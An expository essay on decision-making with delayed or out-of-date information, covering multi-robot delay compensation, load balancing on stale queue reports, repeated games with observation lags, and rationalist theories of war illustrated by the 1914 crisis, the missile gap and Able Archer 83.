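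Suppose the delay is three steps. A robot with an observation delay chooses its action for step 10 at step 10, when it has seen everything up to step 7 and remembers its own actions up to step 9. A robot with an action delay has to choose that action at step 7. It has also seen everything up to step 7, and it knows its actions up to step 9 because it has already queued them. Both robots have the same information, so the same policy is best for both. The delays also add, so a robot that sees two steps late and acts three steps late is in the same position as one that sees five steps late.

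The proof assumes that no robot can see another's queue. If a robot could, it would know its teammate's next three actions, which is impossible under an observation delay because the teammate has not chosen them yet. The robots must also start with the same information under both kinds of delay.

The best policy is the same under observation delays and action delays, but standard learning methods had more trouble with action delays in Sintes and colleagues' experiments. This was partly because the methods credited rewards to the wrong actions. A reward at step 10 may be due to a choice the robot made at step 7, but it arrives just after the choice at step 10. Sintes and colleagues avoided this problem by training a team under an observation delay and then using its policies under an action delay without further training. This worked on Multiwalker, a simulated task in which two-legged robots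 carry a package together.

The usual shortcut for a single robot is to remember only the last state it saw and its own actions since then. Sintes and colleagues prove that this is also enough for a team whose members do not affect each other's surroundings. When they do, it may not be enough, and in one of their examples it led to a different policy. One would expect this from the two stations, because A's guess about B's queue depends on more than A's own actions.

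Often nobody trained the team for delay at all, and retraining it would be expensive. Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, leave such a team's policies alone and place a program between each robot and the messages from its teammates. Each message carries the time at which the teammate sent it. The program does the following:

1. It keeps an estimate of each teammate's state, such as its position and speed.
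2. When a message arrives, it corrects its estimate for the moment when the teammate sent the message. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement.
3. A neural network that has learned how the robots usually move carries the estimate forward to the present.
4. The program gives this estimate to the robot's policy in place of the old message.

For example, if a half-second-old message places a teammate 10 metres down a corridor, moving forward at 2 metres per second, the program might give the policy an estimated current position of 11 metres. If no more messages arrive, the program keeps predicting from the last one.

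Mednikov and Gal tested this on six simulated environments, including a chase and a two-legged walker. They report that it consistently made teams more robust to late and lost messages. It helped most in tasks that required close coordination or where a robot could easily lose its balance.

The network was trained on teams that acted without delay, so it predicts what well-informed teammates would do. Teammates who also get late news may behave differently. The program estimates their positions but does not model their beliefs, which could matter in a team where one robot moves only after hearing from another.

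### Crowds that read the same old report

Unlike teammates, people choosing between supermarket queues usually can't agree on rules before they start, and neither can thousands of separate users submitting computer jobs. If they all receive the same report and respond in the same way, their responses soon make the report wrong.

In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher studied tasks that arrive at a group of servers. Each task chooses a server and waits in its queue. A board shows out-of-date queue lengths. If the board were up to date, joining the shortest queue would often be the best policy.

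Suppose ten servers each take one unit of time, on average, to finish a task. Nine tasks arrive per unit of time, so the servers can keep up. The board refreshes every ten units, so 90 tasks arrive between refreshes. If they all go to the server with the shortest posted queue, it will finish only about ten of them. By the next refresh, its queue will have grown by about 80, and the other servers may be idle. The next 90 tasks will then all go to one of those.

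Mitzenmacher compared this with a rule that uses less information. Each task goes to whichever of two randomly chosen servers has the shorter posted queue. The server that looks least busy is one of the two with probability 2/10, so it gets about 18 of the 90 tasks. The table shows how many tasks some of the servers would get as the number of servers compared for each task varies, assuming that no two posted queues are the same length.

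| Servers each task compares | Least busy server | Second least busy | Fifth least busy | Busiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 27 | 21 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Two | 18 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| One (random choice) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Comparing two servers still sends more tasks to the quieter ones, but not so many that they are overwhelmed before the next refresh.

Mitzenmacher's main simulations had 100 servers, with tasks arriving at 90% of the rate the servers could handle. By a standard formula, a task that chooses a server at random then spends 10 units of time in the system on average. When every task saw the queues as they had been one unit earlier, comparing two servers cut this to 3.2. The average rose to 4.9 with information five units old and 6.7 with information ten units old. Joining the shortest posted queue did worse than choosing at random even when the information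 was only slightly old, especially when the servers were busy. Comparing two servers also beat comparing three over a wide range of ages of information.

But comparing two servers isn't always best. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) compares the rules in one of these simulations as the time between refreshes changes. When the board refreshed more than ten times per unit of time, comparing all 100 servers beat comparing two by over 70%. When refreshes were more than 36 units apart, random choice beat comparing two, and at 100 units it was twice as good.

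### What makes a crowd move together

The crowding occurs because everyone has the same outdated information. Mitzenmacher also simulated tasks with information of different ages, some almost fresh and some very old, keeping the average age the same as before. All the rules did much better, including joining the shortest posted queue, because tasks that arrived together now had different information about the queues and went to different servers.

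Another way to stop the crowding is to have each task add one to the posted queue of the server it chooses, so that the next task sees the new number. The board still doesn't account for finished tasks until the next refresh. In the simulations with 100 servers, when refreshes were far apart, this method worked better than comparing two servers. The designers of TranSend, a real system, used essentially the same solution after they noticed its queue lengths swinging rapidly up and down.

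Mitzenmacher then asked whether a selfish task would follow the two-server rule. He let some tasks look at the whole board and join the shortest posted queue. The table shows the average time each kind of task spent in the system.

| Age of information | Share joining the shortest posted queue | Time for tasks comparing two | Time for tasks joining the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.22 | 2.20 |
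| 1 | 25% | 3.26 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.96 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.71 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.81 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 25% | 8.24 | 10.94 |

When the information is fairly fresh, a task does better by joining the queue reported as shortest. When the information is older, this helps only if few others do it, and with information ten units old, it does not help at all. So an agent needs to know both how old a report is and how many others are acting on it in the same way.

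Joining the shortest posted queue might suit a selfish task with a deadline, even when it is slower on average. When the information was ten units old and 5% of tasks joined the shortest posted queue, those tasks took 7.5 units on average, compared with 7.0 for the rest. But their times varied less, probably because a task that compares only two servers sometimes gets two with very long queues.

### Weighing a report by its age

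The two-server rule does not depend on the age of the report. Dahlin thought tasks could do better by taking it into account. Under his rule, they use the posted queues, the report's age and an estimate of how fast new tasks arrive. From these they work out what share of the new tasks each server should receive for the queues to be equal by the next refresh. Each task then chooses a server at random, with those shares as the probabilities.

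For example, suppose ten servers have posted queues of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, nine new tasks arrive per unit of time, and all the servers finish the same number of tasks between refreshes.

| Time between refreshes | New tasks | Share for the least busy server | Share for the busiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 42% | 0% |
| 10 | 90 | 15% | 5% |
| 100 | 900 | 10.5% | 9.5% |

When the board refreshes often, tasks go mostly to servers with short queues. If refreshes are rare, the differences in queue length on the board are small compared with the number of tasks still to come, so tasks go to servers almost at random.

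In Dahlin's simulations, this did as well as the most aggressive rules when the information was fresh, beat existing rules by as much as 60% when it was moderately old, and still clearly beat random choice when it was older.

The rule can perform badly if its estimate of the report's age or the arrival rate is wrong. Suppose the rule in the example assumes that the board refreshes every unit of time, when it refreshes every ten. Then 42% of the 90 tasks, or about 37, will go to the least busy server, which should get 13 or 14. Dahlin answers that rules that ignore age have the same weakness, because they work well only while the information happens to be fresh enough.

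### Cooperation when defection comes to light late

Unlike the tasks in a queue, two companies that have agreed to keep prices high have to deal with each other again, and each can punish the other for cheating. But a company has more to gain from cheating if it expects the cheating to stay hidden for a while.

One can calculate how much this matters in a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a fixed end. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the other gets less than *P*. The payoffs satisfy *T* > *R* > *P*. A payoff in the next period is worth *δ* times the same payoff now, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1.

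Suppose that both players cooperate until they see a defection and then defect for ever. They see each other's actions *d* periods late, where *d* = 0 means that they see an action before they next have to choose. A player who always cooperates gets a total of

*R* / (1 − *δ*).

A player who starts to defect gets *T* for *d* + 1 periods, until the other player responds, and *P* from then on. The total is

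[*T*(1 − *δ*^(*d*+1)) + *P* *δ*^(*d*+1)] / (1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*^(*d*+1)(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to

*δ*^(*d*+1) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so *δ* must be at least 0.5 without delay. It must be at least 0.71 with a delay of one period, about 0.87 with four and about 0.93 with nine. *δ* can also represent the chance that the relationship continues for another period. Cooperation without delay then requires a relationship that lasts at least two periods on average, and a delay of four periods raises this to nearly eight.

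### Responding late on purpose

In this calculation, both players know exactly how late the news will be. If the delay varies and each player knows only what has reached them, they face something like the two generals' problem. A player who has just learned of a defection does not know whether the others have also heard about it and are about to respond.

In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) solve this by having everyone wait before responding. Suppose two friends post each other presents every weekday. Each parcel is postmarked with the day it was sent and arrives within four working days. The friends can treat the week as five separate games, one for each weekday, so that what they do on a Monday depends only on what happened on earlier Mondays. By the time they have to choose on a Monday, both know everything that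 happened the Monday before.

Fudenberg and colleagues call these separate games threads. If news arrives at most *K* periods late, the players need *K* + 1 threads. Each thread is an ordinary repeated game without delay, except that its periods are further apart, so its discount factor is *δ*^(*K*+1). Players who are patient enough can therefore reach in equilibrium any result that sufficiently patient players could reach without delay. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the condition is the same as before, so the friends lose nothing by waiting until the same day next week to respond. The simulated robots of Lee and colleagues similarly held every observation until it had reached the maximum age.

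Threads do not work perfectly if the post has no maximum delay or sometimes loses parcels, because a parcel may not have arrived when the next period of its thread comes round, however far apart the periods are. Fudenberg and colleagues show that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate in two cases. In the first, there are two players, and any news that arrives is almost always accurate. In the second, the news may be less accurate, but the players can tell each other after every period what they have seen. In both cases, the players space the periods of each thread so widely that news is rarely late, and their strategies can tolerate the few times it is.

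### When late news helps cooperation

If players see each other's actions clearly, delay makes cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that this may not be true if the news is noisy. A company that sees its sales fall may not know whether a partner has cheated or customers have bought less. To deter cheating, the partners have to punish each other after bad news, sometimes when nobody has cheated. They can make these undeserved punishments rarer if they receive their news in batches.

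*Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 15 per period if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 20 and the other gets nothing. The players cannot see each other's actions, only a public signal that is bad with probability 1/4 if both cooperate and 1/2 otherwise.

Suppose the players receive their signals in batches of *n*, and may punish each other only if every signal in a batch is bad. The punishment is to defect from then on. A single defection doubles the chance of a bad signal in that period, so it also doubles the chance that the whole batch is bad. If players who cooperate lose an average of *x* per batch to undeserved punishment, a player who defects once loses another *x* on average. The defection gains 5, so *x* has to be at least 5 to deter it.

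Each player therefore loses 5 per batch, however long the batch is. If the players are very patient, each gets about 15 − 5/*n* per period on average. This is 10 if they see each signal as it arrives, 14 if they see five at a time, and 14.95 if they see a hundred at a time. They don't need a harsher punishment to deter repeated defections, because a second defection in the same batch doubles the chance of punishment again, so the defector loses another 10 on average and gains only 5.

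The players have to be extremely patient for this to work with long batches, because a long run of bad signals is very unlikely. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that with batches of only 20 signals and periods of 0.15 seconds, the players would need to expect their game to last more than 1,000 years. They also describe a more practical version, in which players may punish each other if more than half the signals in a batch are bad. If both cooperate, only a quarter of the signals will be bad on average, so undeserved punishments are rare.

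Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, worked out how much a delay helps when signals arrive one at a time. In their model, a firm can secretly put less effort into its products, and consumers find out the quality of past products only after a delay. High effort gives the firm a payoff of 1 per period while consumers keep buying. Low effort would gain it an extra *G*, but would raise the chance of a bad product from *p* to *q*. For a patient enough firm, the best equilibrium payoff is

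1 − [1 / (1 + *E*)] · *G* / (*q*/*p* − 1),

as long as this is positive. *E* is the expected wait before any news arrives, with later periods discounted. The longer the wait, the more periods of effort the firm's customers can secure with one threat of punishment.

Suppose that *G* is 0.5, that bad products are twice as likely with low effort, and that the firm hardly discounts the future. Its best payoff is 0.5 without delay, and rises to 0.75 with a delay of one period and 0.9 with a delay of four. An unpredictable delay helps the firm less. If each product's quality comes out either at once or after two periods, with equal probability, the average delay is still one period but the best payoff is 0.71, because some news arrives at once and the expected wait for the first piece of news is only 0.75 periods.

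### A laboratory test

These results describe the best equilibria players could reach, and real players may not find them. Evdokimov and Rahman tested this with 248 students, who played the prisoner's dilemma above in pairs. Each period lasted 0.15 seconds in most groups, and each match had a 1 in 700 chance of ending after every period. Some students saw the signals as they occurred, while others saw them only after every 100 periods, or 15 seconds.

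In theory, two players whose choices depend only on the public signals can get at most 20 between them per period in equilibrium without delay. With delay, they can get more than 29. But the students with delayed signals cooperated about 10 percentage points less than those without delay. Without delay or communication, students cooperated about 56% of the time. Delay also lowered the average payoff by about 1.25 per player per period. It lowered payoffs in an earlier pilot too, which had 66 participants and somewhat different rules.

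Much of the difference appeared in the first period. Once Evdokimov and Rahman allowed for what each pair did at the start of a match, the remaining effect of delay was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that students with delayed signals were less willing to risk cooperating from the start. To benefit from the delay, each player would have had to expect the other to cooperate for 100 periods without feedback and to judge the batch as a whole at the end. Other students could announce how often they planned to cooperate and how they would respond to the signals, and they cooperated about 11 percentage points more than those who could not.

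Evdokimov and Rahman also point out that real cartels have often not delayed noisy information. The Joint Executive Committee, which controlled much of US railroad freight in the late nineteenth century, published weekly statistics so that its members could check on each other. The members evidently preferred to find out about cheating early, though this doesn't show that the cartel would have done worse with monthly figures.

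## Misjudging an opponent's strength

Countries in a dispute, unlike the railroads in the cartel, often have reason to hide or exaggerate their strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed how this can lead to wars that leave both sides worse off than an agreement would have.

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that both sides lose lives and money in a war, so however it ends, both would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand. Some leaders may fight because they are irrational, or because other people bear the losses. Fearon asked why rational leaders who take the losses into account might still fail to agree, and he gave two main answers. They may have private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, and reasons to misstate it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

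### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

Slantchev and Tarar give a simple model of the first problem in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). Suppose a country and its rival both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. The rival knows whether it is weak or strong, but the country does not. The country makes one offer, and if the rival rejects it, they go to war.

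| | Rival weak | Rival strong |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's average payoff from war | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Country's average payoff from war | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Shares for the rival that both sides prefer to war | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

A deal is possible with either kind of rival, but no single offer lies in both ranges. A strong rival accepts 0.5 or more, and a weak one 0.2 or more. The country can offer 0.5, which guarantees peace and leaves it with 0.5, or offer 0.2 and hope the rival is weak.

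If *s* is the probability that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth

0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s* = 0.8 − 0.5*s*.

This is more than 0.5 if *s* is below 0.6. In general, the threshold is the difference between the two probabilities of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' costs, which here is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2). If war cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to one third, and the country would make the generous offer at lower values of *s*.

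Now suppose the country relies on an old estimate that *s* is 0.3, when current evidence would put it at 0.7. It makes the low offer, expecting a 30% chance of war, but faces a 70% chance. With the right estimate, it would have offered 0.5 and avoided war.

The mistake lowers the country's payoff by only 0.05, because the low offer is really worth 0.45 to it and the generous one 0.5. The rival loses another 0.09 on average, because a weak rival gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. A country that considers only its own payoff will therefore spend less on keeping its estimate up to date than the two sides together would want.

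A country can also end up at war without making a mistake. If 0.3 is the right estimate, the low offer is still best, but it leads to war 30% of the time, depending on which kind of rival the country faces. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) concludes that explaining an individual war in this way is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Why the rival cannot just say that it is strong

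The country has no reason to believe a rival that announces its strength before the offer, because a weak rival could make the same announcement and, if believed, get 0.5 instead of 0.2. Fearon proves a similar result for a model in which one side can say whatever it likes without penalty. Unless the other side chooses its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same.

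A signal is informative only if a weak or unwilling state would not want to send it. States can mobilize troops, sign alliances, or make public threats that their leaders could not back down from without losing support at home. Many of these signals work because they raise the risk of war, which a determined state fears less than an unwilling one. A signal meant to prevent war by correcting a misjudgment can therefore start one.

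Fearon finds both difficulties in the crisis of July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning hardly changed German leaders' minds, because they knew Russia would want to sound determined whether it was or not. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany supported Austria's plans because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

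In 1904 Russia misjudged how well Japan could fight, whereas the misjudgment in 1914 was mainly about who was willing to fight. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning a war, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one half if it attacked at once. These estimates could not both be right, because the two sides' chances of victory added up to more than 1. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions because they thought Japan would have to settle for less.

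Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved in the previous decade, but it could not use this knowledge to get a better deal. Russia would not have believed claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

### Whether two optimists would go to war

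The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If both expect to win, there may be no division of the prize that satisfies both. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that rational countries could not go to war for this reason.

Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. A 4 beats three of the six possible numbers and loses to two, so the bet looks attractive to Alice if she rolls a 4. But Bob will refuse if he has rolled 3 or less. If he agrees, a 4 can at best tie, so Alice should refuse too. Bob can work this out as well, so nobody bets with a 4, and by the same reasoning nobody bets with a 5. That leaves only sixes, and since two sixes tie and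 both players would still pay the fee, nobody bets.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same thing happens with war under four main conditions:

1. The two sides share a common prior.
2. When war is about to start, this is common knowledge.
3. Either side can avoid war by choosing a settlement.
4. The terms of the settlement may depend on how strong the sides really are, but not on what they do during the crisis.

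The proof averages over all the situations in which war would break out. For both sides to choose to fight, each must expect at least as much on average from war, after its costs, as from the settlement. But the two probabilities of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares in the settlement. Since war also has costs, the two sides cannot both be right to prefer it.

The result can fail without a common prior, because each side may attribute the other's confidence to a different starting opinion and learn nothing from it. Fearon, citing Harsanyi, assumed a common prior. He classed it as bounded rationality when analysts with the same facts disagree because war is complicated. But some kinds of poor reasoning still do not make Blainey's argument work. Fey and Ramsay show that war cannot occur even if leaders ignore bad news or learn nothing from the absence of a report.

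Slantchev and Tarar object mainly to the third condition, which lets either side prevent a war by choosing the settlement. A country can't always refuse a war the way a person can refuse a bet. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and loses 0.25 by fighting, so that war is worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second side would rather fight. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules it can't, even when there is no uncertainty, because the first side can choose the settlement.

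They also object to fixing the terms in advance, because countries in a crisis are bargaining over them. Fey and Ramsay fixed the terms, in the fourth condition, to exclude a kind of war that has nothing to do with optimism. If a country that stands firm gets everything when the other side chooses to negotiate, both will stand firm and fight even if they know everything about each other.

The argument over the second condition concerns the last moment before war. In the example with the territory, a rival that rejects the low offer reveals that it is strong. The country would now like to offer 0.5, but the game allows no second offer. Fey and Ramsay point out that with a "hot line" available, one side would always want to call and settle. Slantchev and Tarar give two replies:

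- **One rejection may not be enough to end the optimism.** Suppose the rival may win with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and that the country gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, the country makes the lowest offer. A rejection raises the probability of the strongest type to 0.48. If the country could make one more final offer, it would still choose one that the strongest type would reject.
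- **A hot line that always works removes the reason to make concessions.** If the country can stop any war by making yet another offer, it will never offer anything better than the status quo. Its rival can then neither fight nor get a better deal.

The disagreement is partly about what "mutual optimism" means. Slantchev and Tarar call the country optimistic if it thinks the rival weak enough to make the low offer worthwhile. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that this is optimism about whether the rival will accept the offer. By their definition, both sides are optimistic when their expected payoffs from war add up to more than the whole prize. They also hold that both sides must have private information.

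The two definitions give different answers in the example. If *s* is 0.5, the country makes the low offer, and a strong rival rejects it and fights. By Slantchev and Tarar's definition, both sides were optimistic. But the country expected only 0.45 from a war and the rival expected 0.5. These add up to less than 1, so both sides would have preferred some divisions to fighting. The country made the low offer as a gamble on getting a favorable deal, not because it expected to do well in a war.

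When both sides have private information and either can start a war, even pessimists may fight. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) gives an example in which each country gets 0.5 from peace. One country in three has a hidden weakness. The others beat such a country with probability 0.65, and all other contests are even. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A country without the weakness then has a 55% chance of winning on average, so it expects 0.45 from war, and peace looks better.

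Peace is one equilibrium of this game, but in another, every country without the weakness attacks. Each reasons that its decision matters only if the other side won't attack, which would mean that the other side has the weakness and war is worth 0.55. Two countries without the weakness therefore fight, although neither expected to gain from war on average. The same paper describes a game in which two optimistic countries stay at peace. So whether both sides expect to win does not reliably predict whether they will fight.

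### When the estimates are right but power is shifting

Better information would prevent the war in the territory example, but not wars that result from Fearon's other main cause, which can occur even when both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose now that the territory yields 1 every year and that a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today, so permanent control is worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1 in total. Everyone knows that the rival is weak this year and will be strong from next year on. If the country attacks now, it wins with probability 0.7, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

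If the country waits, its rival can give it at most the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival will be strong enough to leave the country only 0.3 a year, which is what the country could then expect from fighting. Those later payments are worth another 2.7 today. The country therefore gets at most 3.7 from peace, and it attacks.

Both sides would do better if the country received 0.65 every year forever. The rival would get 3.5 in total, compared with 2 from a war. But the rival cannot commit to this, and next year it would demand more. More accurate intelligence would only make the country more certain that it should attack. Fearon suggests the rival might instead give up some of the sources of its future strength, as states did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries when they compensated each other for gains in territory.

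A country that thinks its information is out of date should therefore ask whether it has misjudged the rival's current strength or correctly expects that strength to change soon. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that most work on the causes of war focuses too much on information. He says informational explanations often account poorly for long wars and give an odd reading of some historical cases. Long wars are hard to explain this way because fighting shows how strong each side is, so a war that began with a misjudgment should become easier to settle as it goes on.

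### A reputation for fighting

A rival that faces one opponent after another has a further reason to misstate its strength, because each fight may affect what later opponents believe about it. Fearon thinks this can explain why a small country, such as Finland facing the Soviet Union, would fight a war it expects to lose.

Reinhard Selten's chain-store game is the standard model of this. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a different competitor decides whether to open a shop. In the lecture slides *Chain store paradox*, a competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the chain gives way, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain starts a price war. The chain gets more than 1 if nobody enters, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. Suppose *b* is 0.5.

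If everyone knows these payoffs, the chain never fights. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. Since the last competitor will enter whatever happens, fighting in the nineteenth town gains the chain nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. This seemed wrong to Selten himself, who thought a sensible chain would fight early to scare off later competitors.

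Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small amount of doubt about the chain's payoffs changes this. Suppose competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers to fight whenever someone enters. One can find the equilibrium by starting from the end:

1. **One town left.** An ordinary chain gives way, so the competitor faces a fight only if the chain is tough. It stays out if it thinks the probability of this is above 0.5.
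2. **Two towns left.** An ordinary chain would like to pass for tough. But if it always fought, a fight would prove nothing and the last competitor's belief would not change. If that belief is below 0.5, the chain fights just often enough that a fight raises it to 0.5. The total chance of a fight is then the present belief divided by 0.5. This is above one half, and the competitor stays out, if the present belief is above 0.25.
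3. **Three or more towns left.** The same reasoning halves the threshold with each extra town. It is 0.125 with three towns left and 0.0625 with four. With *n* towns left it is *b*^*n*.

A belief of 0.1 is below the threshold for three towns and above the one for four. Competitors therefore stay out while four or more towns remain, so the chain faces no entry in the first 17. With three towns left, a competitor faces a 40% chance of a fight and enters. An ordinary chain then fights one time in three. If it gives way once, everyone knows it is not tough, and all later competitors enter.

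Even a 1% chance that the chain is tough would protect it in the first 14 towns. Since no competitor enters during this time, the chain never has to show what it would do, and the competitors' belief that it is tough stays at 10%. An ordinary chain can thus keep its reputation for years without fighting anyone, much as the challenger in an earlier section stayed unsure about its rival because it never attacked.

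### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many American leaders believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. The US government has since declassified its intelligence estimates from these years.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
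|---|---|
| August 1958 | First few in 1959, possibly 100 a year later and 500 within two or three years |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in service |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

The last change came mainly from photographs taken by the new Corona satellites. The first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Historians now generally put the number of operational launchers in 1961 at about four, so even the September estimate was too high.

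The early estimates mostly covered what Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had decided to build very few of the first missiles, which were huge and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for a better design. He encouraged the Americans' mistake, claiming in 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. As in Fearon's account, he had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. But American analysts could not safely ignore him while they were unable to see most of the Soviet Union.

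By the time the estimates fell, the United States had made several decisions that were hard to reverse. It had agreed to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy had won the presidency in 1960 after campaigning on the missile gap, and in March 1961 he asked Congress to build Polaris missile submarines faster and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

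The false estimate explains only part of this. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the government expanded the programs anyway. Domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services also contributed.

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, so he could no longer expect to gain anything by exaggerating the number. A year later he was secretly moving shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for this weakness.

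### The Able Archer exercise

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It mattered whether Soviet leaders knew, as NATO did, that it was only an exercise. Relations between the two sides were very bad, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs of preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

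During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. He did not know at the time how worried the Soviet side might be.

American officials later disagreed about how dangerous this had been. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. It noted that they had not prepared their forces as a whole for combat, and treated much of their talk about war as propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret material, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger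 without realising it. The government declassified most of the board's report in 2015.

The historian Simon Miles has since argued, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent attack. He draws on Warsaw Pact archives and notes that the Soviet military knew NATO's yearly exercises well. There is good evidence that some Soviet units raised their alert, but much less that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering an attack. The American analysts of 1984 faced the same difficulty as the German leaders of 1914. Soviet statements of fear were weak evidence of real fear, because they might turn Western voters against the new missiles even if they were untrue.

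### Evidence from many disputes

Historians choose cases like these partly because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often misjudged strength leads to war. Researchers who compare many disputes have trouble measuring private information because governments keep it secret. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, Bas and Schub (2016) measured it using secret alliances that later became known, since a state with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than its opponent thinks. They found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave the two sides more reason to be overconfident. This supports the link between private information and war, although states may also seek secret allies because they already expect a fight.

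In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) found that serious military disputes were less likely when states had reconnaissance satellites, the kind that ended the missile gap. Satellites can correct wrong estimates and also make surprise attacks harder to prepare, and the result does not show which effect matters more. Countries with satellites also tend to be richer and better armed, and statistical controls may not fully account for those differences.

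## Common errors about what other people know

American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles mainly because they could not see the missiles. People also misjudge others even when they have the facts they need, because they reason badly about who knows what. Psychologists and economists have found that many people make several of these mistakes in the same direction, so the mistakes are partly predictable.

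Suppose the owner of a firm knows its value, and a buyer who does not know it makes an offer. The table shows how four common errors could affect them.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Projecting one's own information | The owner knows that the firm is failing and assumes that the buyer can tell. |
| Ignoring what others' choices reveal | The buyer knows that the owner knows the firm's value, but learns nothing from the owner's willingness to sell. |
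| Underrating others' reasoning | The buyer assumes that the owner has not thought about the offer and will answer at random. |
| Lumping different situations together | The buyer predicts the owner's answer from all past sales, including those in which a bank forced the owner to sell. |

### Projecting one's own information

In a 1990 experiment, some people tapped out the rhythm of a song and others tried to name it. The tappers expected the listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners named only 3 songs out of 120. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) gives this as an example of how people overestimate how much of their information others share. People who only listened also expected far too many correct answers if they had been told the song, but not if they hadn't, so the tappers were not just overrating their own tapping.

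Economists call this error the curse of knowledge. Madarász models it with a number *ρ* between 0 and 1. If the true probability that someone else has a piece of information is *p*, a person who has that information believes the probability is

(1 − *ρ*)*p* + *ρ*.

For example, if *p* is 0.2 and *ρ* is 0.5, the person thinks there is a 60% chance that the other person knows. When *ρ* is 1, people think everyone knows whatever they know. The model does not change their beliefs about information they lack.

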